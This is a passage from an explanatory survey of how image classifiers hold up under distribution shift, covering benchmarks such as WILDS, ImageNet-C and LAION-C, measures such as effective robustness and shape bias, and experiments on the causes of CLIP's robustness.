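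ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unmodified photographs, but its creators kept only those that a standard network, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger models. This pattern comes from how the creators chose the images. A score on ImageNet-A can help compare strong models, but it doesn't estimate accuracy in any natural setting.

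### Cameras, satellites and hospitals

WILDS includes datasets of wildlife, satellite and medical images. In one of these, iWildCam, a model identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the wild. The test photographs come from cameras that weren't used for training, so the angles, lighting and backgrounds differ.

In FMoW, short for Functional Map of the World, models identify the use of a building or piece of land from a satellite image. Training images date from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018. Koh and colleagues score each model on the region of the world where it does worst, so the test reflects both new construction over time and uneven coverage of regions.

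Camelyon17 contains images of small patches of tissue from breast cancer patients, and the model decides whether each patch includes tumour. The test patches come from a hospital that isn't in the training data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so the colours can differ even when the disease looks the same.

### The linear trend

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models to find out how closely a model's accuracy on shifted data follows its accuracy on data from the distribution it was trained on. They measured both accuracies for each model and plotted one against the other.

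A straight line through ordinary percentages eventually stops fitting, because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. For example, one model from before the deep-learning era scored 35.1% on ImageNet. The formula above predicts 18.8% on ImageNet-V2, but the model scored 24.1%. Miller and colleagues therefore rescaled each accuracy with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 97.7% becomes 2. After rescaling, a gain of a few percentage points near 100% is larger than the same gain near 50%.

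On this scale, a straight line fit the results for 219 models on ImageNet-V2 with an R² of 0.996. R² is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, so ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on the new images almost perfectly. For FMoW, R² was 0.984. For iWildCam, it was 0.881 among models first trained on ImageNet but only 0.536 among models trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines.

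The trend held for methods as different as deep networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changing the amount of training data or the length of training moved models along the same line. More data from the same source therefore improved accuracy under shift only to the extent that it improved ordinary accuracy.

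The Ben-David bound allows models with the same source error to differ widely in a new domain. On most of these datasets they hardly differed, but on Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. A hospital choosing between these models by their published accuracy would have had little idea which would work on its own slides.

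The cause is uncertain. Strong data augmentation, which artificially varies the training images, reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it. Miller and colleagues also suggest that many patches from one slide look alike, so the test set contains fewer independent examples than its size implies. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, near-duplicate test images increased the variation.

### Effective robustness

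Because models with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better on shifted images too, a high score on shifted images may reflect general skill and no special robustness. Taori and colleagues separate the two by subtracting what the trend predicts. If acc₁ is a model's ordinary accuracy, acc₂ its accuracy under shift, and β the trend among standard models, then its effective robustness is

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

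Suppose a model scores 75% on ImageNet. The trend for ImageNet-V2 predicts 1.11 × 75 − 20.2, or about 63%. If the model scores 69% on ImageNet-V2, its effective robustness is 6 points.

Effective robustness can rank two models differently from accuracy. Suppose one model scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on ImageNet-V2, and another scores 90% and 76%. The trend predicts ImageNet-V2 scores of 68.6% for the first and 79.7% for the second, so their effective robustness is 6.4 and −3.7 points. The second is still the better choice for someone who only wants the most correct answers on the new images.

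For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift when a developer modifies a given model. One of their tests takes the worst prediction among neighbouring frames of a video. Models trained to withstand tiny, deliberately harmful changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, meaning that they lost less accuracy than other models with similar accuracy on unshifted data. But they were still 8.5 points less accurate on those frames, on average, than the ordinary models they were derived from.

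### A Gaussian model of the trend

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which a linear trend arises. There are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each image is a list of d numbers, x, scattered around the centre of its class, yμ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ answers according to the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy depends on how far the class centre lies from the boundary, measured in units of the spread:

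accuracy = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

New conditions multiply the centre by α, push it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by γ. Substituting these into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)

The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier. The last term varies between classifiers, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d because a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. With d = 100,000, β = 0.5 and σ = γ = 1, it is below 0.005 with 95% probability, which changes accuracy by less than 0.2 points. If α = 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to about 92%, and one with 84% falls to about 76%. The classes have moved closer together by the same factor for both classifiers, so neither has any special robustness.

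The model holds only if the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier. A change in a shortcut feature, such as the grass behind the cows, violates this condition because the shift lies along a direction that the classifier uses. Pretraining on other data can also break the independence, because that data may contain information about the new conditions.

A linear trend also depends on the random variation keeping its shape. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 test images. The linear fit had an R² of 0.44 when the noise was independent in each pixel, and 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. This supports the model's explanation for one kind of exception, though real shifts, such as images from a new hospital, are much more complicated.

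### How the trend can reverse

In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues proved that a classifier's error on shifted data must be high under certain conditions, and they showed how mislabelled training data can produce those conditions. They divide features into signal features, which determine the label, and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it, and they consider shifts that change only the nuisance features.

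A model trained until it fits every label also fits the wrong ones. Signal features can't predict the wrong labels, so the model memorises them using nuisance features. This may do little harm on images similar to the training images, but it makes the model sensitive to any change in the nuisance features.

For a linear classifier, let m be the number of nuisance features it uses, with weights between τ and M in size. Suppose the shift pushes against those weights by at least γ on average, with random variation σ, and let C be the highest score the classifier gives to any image. If C is no more than τγm, the probability that the shift turns a positive answer negative is at least

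1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.2, σ = 1 and C = 1, a classifier that uses 100 nuisance features has a guaranteed error of at least 39% on images it had correctly classified as positive. With 400 nuisance features, the guaranteed minimum is 99.8%. Adding training data with the same rate of wrong labels gives the classifier more wrong labels to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, adding such data raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift.

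They also trained more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW in which region was a misleading cue to the label. With clean labels, ordinary and shifted accuracy rose together. When they corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5 and trained the networks to fit all the labels, networks with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. When they stopped training before the networks had memorised the wrong labels, the relation was positive again, but weaker. The experiment shows that the relation can reverse, but not that this is common, because the labels were much noisier than most developers would accept.

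Other evidence suggests that reversals may not be rare. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), found that an overall upward trend can hide large groups of images for which the trend is downward.

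For example, suppose one model scores 70% on four-fifths of the shifted images and 50% on the rest, while a second model, with higher ordinary accuracy, scores 82% and 35%. Their overall scores are 66% and 72.6%, so the second looks safer, although it is 15 points worse on a fifth of the images. Salaudeen and colleagues searched standard test sets for groups like that fifth, and some made up over half of the set. Such a search could find some groups by chance, but the images within them shared recognisable features, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

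*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular tests show a linear trend because they leave out harmful changes in shortcuts. If so, a strong trend on a test set partly reflects which images its creators collected, and gives limited assurance about a new place where a shortcut fails.

### Satellite models in 2026

*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight large models, all pretrained on satellite imagery, across 11 tasks, using pairs of datasets that differ in ways such as source, period, location or sensor. The models did about 20% worse out of distribution, whatever their size, architecture or training method. They were about as robust as both general-purpose vision models and models trained from labelled examples for a single task.

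No model was the most robust under every kind of shift. When Doerksen and Kerner retrained every parameter of the models for the task, the top three each came first on one or two of the five types of shift. An average robustness score would therefore be a poor guide for someone who expects a particular change, such as a new satellite.

*GeoCrossBench* reports similar results when the sensor changes. The best specialised satellite models did not outperform DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. The models also could not use the extra information in additional spectral bands, which are measurements at further wavelengths of light, and performance fell by 5% to 25% when the test images included these bands.

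### Predicting accuracy without labels

A developer entering a new region often has plenty of images but no labels, so it would help to predict accuracy from the images alone. One method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold on familiar data so that the share of images above it equals the model's accuracy. The predicted accuracy on new images is the share of them above the same threshold. Another method, agreement, compares several models' answers, on the assumption that models that agree more are usually right more often.

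*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of this kind on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect order, 0 is no relation, and −1 is an exactly reversed order. It counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

| Dataset | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods out of ten |
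|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.794 | 0.973 | 5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.961 | 0.838 | 4 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.742 | 0.926 | 4 |
| FMoW | 0.964 | 0.859 | 4 |
| iWildCam | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.503 | 0.197 | 1 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 |

The two methods do best on ImageNet-V2, where developers hardly need them because ordinary accuracy already ranks the models almost perfectly. On Camelyon17, where ordinary accuracy is a poor guide, ranking models by agreement tends to put the worse ones higher. One possible explanation is that models relying on the same misleading colour agree with one another and are all wrong, but the benchmark does not test this.

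Shortcuts seem to cause trouble for these methods. Yu and colleagues found that the methods performed poorly on three datasets designed around misleading cues. In one, trained models confidently classified blond men as not blond, because most blond people in the training images were women. When the researchers split an ordinary dataset by category, the methods worked reasonably well on each part, so a change in the mix of images does not by itself make them fail.

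Agreement can work even when the models' confidence is inaccurate. According to an appendix to *ODP-Bench*, confidence was much less reliable on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, than on ImageNet-R, yet agreement ranked the models better on RxRx1. For satellite images, *Predicting out-of-domain performance under geographic distribution shifts* proposes a different signal, the distance between regions in a model's internal representation of images and locations.

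A method for predicting accuracy can rank models perfectly and still get their accuracies wrong. If three models have true accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%, a method that predicts 80%, 90% and 95% has a rank correlation of 1, even though it overstates the best model's accuracy by 25 percentage points.

### Comparing finished models

These studies mostly compare models that differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell why one is more robust than another. In Taori and colleagues' collection, most of the accurate models furthest above the trend were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. But two models trained on the same 300 million images had effective robustness of 1.1 and −0.23 points. These two also differed in architecture and training method, and the comparison can't separate the effects. CLIP also lies well above the trend, which *Data Determines Distributional Robustness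 in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes to its training data.

In natural image test sets, several properties can change together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Recht and colleagues suggested that object size, photographic filters or unusual poses might make some ImageNet-V2 images harder, but these properties vary together in ordinary photographs. In Camelyon17, images from a new hospital can differ in both staining procedure and scanner.

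Miller and colleagues could separate two possible causes of the accuracy loss on rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10, which are that models are fitted to the original collection and that the new images are harder. They tested models trained on ImageNet, which had not been fitted to either the original or the rebuilt sets. The gap between these models' accuracies on the original and rebuilt sets was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10, so fitting a model to the original collection seems to cause part of the usual loss. But the ImageNet models still did somewhat worse on the rebuilt sets, so the new images are probably also harder for current models, even though people classify both about equally well.

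## Artificial corruptions and controlled changes to images

Researchers can use software to change one property of a photograph and compare the model's predictions before and after. This lets them separate causes of failure that natural test sets mix together. A corruption is a change that degrades the image, such as added noise, blur or fog. The altered photograph keeps its original label, so researchers don't have to collect or label new images.

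### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs. Three are types of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are types of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), and four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness). The rest are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 altered versions.

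Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train models on these corruptions, because the corruptions would then no longer be new to the models. They supplied four additional corruptions for tuning.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the scoring compares each model with AlexNet. If E(s, c) is the share of images that a model misclassifies under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

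CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for the model / [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for AlexNet

Mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

AlexNet misclassified 81.9% of foggy images on average, according to the error rates in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021). ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 66% for fog, so it misclassified about 54% of foggy images on average (0.66 × 81.9). For JPEG compression, its average error is lower, at about 47%, but its corruption error is higher, at 77%, because AlexNet misclassified only 60.7% of the compressed images.

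A model can achieve a low mCE simply by being more accurate on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version, which subtracts each model's error on clean images first. ResNet-50's clean error is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%, so the relative corruption error for fog is

(54 − 23.9) / (81.9 − 43.5) ≈ 79%

For JPEG compression, the same calculation gives about 133%. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet, but its accuracy fell slightly more under corruption.

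Not every later network followed this pattern. ResNeXt-50 had a clean error only one point below ResNet-50's, yet its mCE was 68.2% and its relative mCE 88.6%. Small differences in mCE are less informative because they can come from how a network was trained. Hendrycks (2021) reports an mCE of 80.6% for a ResNet-50 trained with different code, about four points worse than the earlier ResNet-50's.

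The average also gives every corruption equal weight, however often it occurs in practice. For example, a car's camera may record motion blur every day but almost never look through frosted glass.

A companion set, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. When the image's scale changed gradually, a smaller network, ResNet-18, gave different answers for neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. A vehicle that tracks objects through video would have to smooth out these shifts in the network's answers.

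### Shape against texture

Cue-conflict experiments test which cues a model uses, which corruptions alone don't show. Researchers combine the shape of one object with the texture of another and record which one the model names. People mostly name the shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) gave a ResNet-50 a picture of a cat with elephant skin. It assigned a probability of 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a lemur) and 9.6% to black swan, which left almost nothing for any kind of cat.

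The usual score is the shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither cue don't count. On the standard set of 1,280 images, networks such as ResNet-50 typically choose the texture 70% to 80% of the time, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

Networks can use texture as a shortcut, which fails when an object's surface changes. Geirhos and Michaelis retrained the same network on stylised photographs, whose textures came from other images, and it learned to rely on shape instead. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylised photographs had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 69.3%, down from 76.7%. This fits the idea that relying on texture makes a network fragile, although the greater variety of training images may also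 have helped.

Whether current models rely more on texture or shape still depends on their training. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard vision models mostly followed texture on a small cue-conflict set, while models trained with guidance from language followed shape much more often.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found faults in both the images and the score used for these comparisons. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between people was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, so many of the textures were evidently hard to recognise.

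The shape-bias score also doesn't measure how well a model recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues point out that a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that gets 80% and 20% right. A model's shape bias can also rise because the model has become worse at recognising textures.

Restricting the answers to the test's 16 classes also affects the measured shape bias. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes available, ordinary convolutional networks recognised 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures on average. With the restricted list, they recognised 20% and 30%. Dividing the shape average by the sum of the two averages gives a shape bias of 16% with all the classes and 40% with the restricted list, for the same networks and images.

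Even the background affects the result. *Visual Anagrams* describes a test in which researchers removed the conflicting texture from behind the object. This raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as stylised training does on the standard images, without any change to the networks. Studies also average scores differently. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median over classes rather than one ratio for all images. The basic finding that ImageNet training encourages reliance on texture is fairly secure, but a difference of a few points between two modern models probably means little.

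Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 source images, 20 classes and clearer cues. People's agreement rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. REFINED-BIAS scores sensitivity to each cue separately and keeps every class available as an answer.

### Corruptions that are no longer new

Clean ImageNet photographs contain little frost or heavy noise, so ImageNet-C tests whether a model trained only on them can handle unfamiliar images. Web data contains a great deal of both. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images, and easily found examples resembling the corruptions in ImageNet-C. This overlap is called domain contamination, which means that the training data includes images from a domain the test assumes to be new. A web-trained model's high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect training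 on similar images.

Familiarity does not make a corruption harmless, however. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested CLIP and DINOv2, two general-purpose vision models trained on hundreds of millions of images, under nine common changes. They averaged accuracy over a range of strengths. Glass blur lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.4% to 59.0%, and DINOv2's from 86.6% to 82.9%. JPEG compression, which is everywhere on the web, still cost them 3.3 and 2.0 points. (The comparison between the two models is not a fair contest, because DINOv2 had a classifier trained on labelled images and CLIP did not.)

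Liu and colleagues also measured the effect on each model's embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, scaled to length 1, that represents an image's content. Different versions of one photograph should have nearly the same embedding. The researchers measured instability as the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the versions, where 0 means that the embedding never changes. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew, so a developer who had fitted the line on labelled images could estimate a corruption's effect on accuracy for new images without labelling them.

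Model size had no consistent effect on stability. Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 model was more stable. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) similarly found in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* that robustness does not necessarily increase with model size or training set size.

### How LAION-C works

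Li and colleagues designed six distortions to test web-trained models on less familiar images. Ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain these distortions, and each has five intensity levels.

| Distortion | What the software does | Weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of a grid with another photograph of similar colour | 4 × 4 to 28 × 28 tiles |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 to 20 regions |
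| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short line segments | 224 to 60 vertical sections |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Alters the brightness of a 14 × 14 grid in a checkerboard pattern | 50 to as much as 255 brightness levels |

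The images come from 285 ImageNet classes, grouped into 16 superclasses: ball, bird, boat, bottle, butterfly, car and truck, cat, chair, dog, fish, fruit, instrument, primate, snake, timekeeping and tool. Applying six distortions at five levels each to 273 photographs per superclass gives about 131,000 images. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

Li and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that LAION-C images are less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C images. Models scored much lower on LAION-C, and by a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C was about 70 from the web images, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. The lower scores are weak evidence because the researchers had adjusted the strongest level of each distortion until either people or a standard model did no better than chance. The distance is more convincing, though it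 depends on features from a CLIP model.

The two tests still rank models similarly. Across 40 models, their rank correlation was 0.66, which means they put two randomly chosen models in the same order about 83% of the time. The main advantage of LAION-C is that it separates strong models whose ImageNet-C scores are close together.

Li and colleagues tested whether the distorted images still contained enough information by further training a large model on images with the same distortions. Its accuracy on images with the strongest vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so it had originally failed mostly because it did not use information that was still in the images. Its accuracy on the strongest mosaics rose only from 14.7% to 47.7%, so some of the information in those images may be gone.

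### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen students took part in the human experiment, in a dark room with a fixed viewing distance. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practised on other distortions first, so that the tested ones would be new to them. High accuracy earned them a bonus. Each student classified 600 images, for a total of 11,400 classifications.

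The table gives average accuracy over the five levels, in per cent. The two EVA models are large vision models with the highest overall scores in the published results.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
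| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or exceed the best human observers, whereas people were far ahead a few years earlier. The overall averages support this, but the models' advantage varies with the type of image change. On mosaics, the best person beat every model in the published table, and EVA-G scored slightly below the average person. On glitched images, EVA02-L almost equalled the best person. The models' large lead comes from geometric shapes, stickers and the checkerboard.

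The overall "best person" score of 55.2% combines the top scores of different people, because each student saw only two of the six distortions. About six people saw each distortion, and a larger group would probably have included someone better. The time limit may also have lowered people's scores. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the multimodal models of late 2026.

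Models and people probably reached their answers differently. At the strongest level, geometric shapes cover about 93% of the object and stickers about 92%. Li and colleagues suggest that models recognise the remaining background. If so, they are using a shortcut that works on these images but might fail on a bird photographed indoors.

They also compared the mistakes. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 60% of images. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of images. Error consistency measures agreement beyond that level:

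κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agreed on 70% of images, κ would be 0.18 / 0.48, or about 0.38. Real models had κ values of at most about 0.45, where 1 would mean mistakes on exactly the same images. A model with human-level accuracy may therefore fail on images that people don't find difficult.

### Gradual changes with CNS-Bench

LAION-C gives up realism to make its corruptions novel, for example by turning an image into a mosaic of other photographs. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tried to keep both realism and control by generating images with Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text. Their test has 14 changes of weather and style, such as snow, fog or a cartoon look, at five severities.

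Asking for "a dog in snow" would often produce a different dog in a different pose. Instead, Dünkel and colleagues trained a small set of adjustments to the image generator for each class and each change. If θ stands for the generator's parameters, then

new θ = θ + s · adjustment

where s sets the amount of snow. An image forms over many steps, and the early steps settle its layout. By applying the adjustment only in the later steps, they kept the dog roughly where it was while the snow increased.

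This makes it possible to find a failure point, the smallest s at which a model misclassifies a given image. An average over severities doesn't show this point. A model with accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% at the five levels averages 70%, and so does one with 85% at the first four levels and 10% at the last. The second model is better at the three middle levels but far less reliable in the heaviest snow. In tests of more than 40 classifiers, Dünkel and colleagues found that the ranking of models depended on both the type of change and its severity.

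Generated images have their own faults. Before any snow was added, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognised only 74% of the generated images, and only 68% when the researchers did not first tune the generator to ImageNet's classes. Strong adjustments can also erase the object. An automatic filter removed 88% of the images that no longer showed their class, along with 12% of the valid ones. A filter based on CLIP alone removed 36% of the valid images, many of them hard to classify, which made the classifier look more robust than it was.

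### What averages hide

Because corrupted images come in pairs with their originals, researchers can follow each image individually. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, sort the pairs into five groups:

- right before and after
- right before, wrong after (a harmful flip)
- wrong before, right after (a correction)
- wrong both times with the same answer
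- wrong both times with different answers

The fall in accuracy equals the share of harmful flips minus the share of corrections. If accuracy on 1,000 images falls from 80% to 75%, there may have been 50 harmful flips and no corrections, or 150 harmful flips and 100 corrections. In the second case, the model is much less stable, but its loss of accuracy is the same.

Even these five counts can miss a change that matters. Wei and colleagues give an example with two images of the same class. Before the change, the system is right about both, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. Afterwards, it is right about one with confidence 0.6 and wrong about the other with confidence 0.8. Suppose the system acts on an answer only when its confidence is at least 0.8. If it is still right about the image that began at 0.9, it merely stops acting on that image. If it is now wrong about that image, a correct action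 has become an incorrect one. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing each image's result before the change with its result afterwards.

How much detail is worth keeping depends on the question. Wei and colleagues proved that the two separate lists of predictions, plus the number of images in each class classified correctly both times, are enough to bound how often an answer stays right but falls below the threshold. The full five counts do not tighten that bound, but in 195 of 450 cases they narrowed the possible range for how often correct actions become incorrect.

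### Do artificial corruptions predict real failures?

Wei and colleagues also used pairing to test whether software corruptions predict failures under real camera conditions. They used sets of ImageNet photographs that other researchers had printed or displayed on a screen, then photographed again under many camera and lighting conditions. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the images it had classified correctly, applied nine corruptions at two severities, and ranked the images by the average probability the classifier gave to the right class.

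Retesting the riskiest 20% of images found 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions, whereas a random 20% would find about 20%. Ranking images by the classifier's confidence on the clean image found 58% and 36%, so the corruptions added useful information, but confidence alone predicted many of the failures. When the researchers swapped scores between images of the same class, the ranking did only slightly better than chance, so the corruptions had identified individual fragile images, not just difficult classes.

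Under the most extreme print conditions, the ranking was close to chance even without swapping, because most images failed and there was little left to predict. The test also covers fewer conditions than real use. A photograph of a printed page has real blur, glare and sensor noise, but it can't show how fog thickens with distance or how wet roads reflect headlights.

It is easier to predict which images a model will fail on than how much accuracy it will lose. Artificial fog more than doubled ResNet-50's error, from 23.9% to about 54%, but the object detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested in real fog lost at most 3% of their clear-day score. A model's score on artificial corruptions therefore doesn't predict how much accuracy it will lose on a foggy road. The artificial fog may not be too severe, though, because the models, tasks and density of fog all differed.

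Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that artificial test sets fail to measure how well models handle real shifts, and they describe several attempts to narrow the gap. ImageNet-3DCC computes effects such as fog from the scene's 3D layout, and another set combines corruptions in pairs. A third, ImageNet-C̄, uses ten corruptions chosen to look as different as possible from the 15 in ImageNet-C, which helps reveal models tuned to the original set. Software corruptions work well for finding weaknesses and comparing versions of one model, but estimating accuracy in a particular place still requires images from that place.

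## Experiments that change the training data or the method

In a training experiment, researchers change one ingredient, such as the images or the loss function, retrain the model and compare the results. This can separate causes that can't be told apart by comparing finished models. Many of these experiments concern CLIP because it was much more accurate on shifted images than earlier models.

### Why CLIP was a surprise

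OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web and the text that went with them. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into an embedding and one that does the same for text. Training moved each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short description of every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP compares the image with each. If s_k is the similarity between the image and class k, then

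probability of class k = e^(s_k/γ) / Σ e^(s_j/γ)

where the sum runs over all the classes and γ is a number set in training. With γ = 0.01 and only two classes, similarities of 0.28 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat" give "dog" a probability of about 95%. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model has not trained on labelled images from the dataset in question.

By 2021, several years of work on training methods had produced almost no effective robustness on test sets such as ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) then tested zero-shot CLIP on seven naturally shifted datasets. The gap between CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted images was up to 75% smaller than for ordinary models, so a 40-point loss might shrink to 10.

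The improvement had limits. CLIP read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, fewer than a very simple classifier working on raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images resembling those digits. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that, outside natural shifts, CLIP was generally no more robust than standard ImageNet models.

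### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible explanations for its robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of language in training, the use of written class descriptions at test time, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching images and text together and pushes other pairs apart.

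They ruled out dataset size because of the earlier finding that more data from the same source moves a model along the linear trend, not above it.

To test the effect of language, they needed a dataset with both captions and class labels, so they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs and called the result ImageNet-Captions. They then trained one network on the images and text, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with class labels. Both followed roughly the same linear trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Using the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

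This comparison is less conclusive for some shifts than for others. The network trained on full captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet but only 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and a real difference in robustness could be hard to see at such low accuracy.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept a varied set of images but removed nearly all the language. They used YFCC-15M, which contains about 15 million captioned Flickr images. They started with a network that had learned from the images alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. The fine-tuned network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

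The remaining explanations, class descriptions and contrastive training, did no better. In more than a hundred variations of the class descriptions, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and by no more than it would from mixing in random guesses. Models trained with three contrastive methods on ImageNet alone had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Language helps indirectly, since captions let developers use varied web images without paying people to label them consistently. But these experiments don't identify which properties of the distribution matter. CLIP might have learned more general features from varied photographs, or its training data might have included images like those in the tests.

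### Removing near-duplicates

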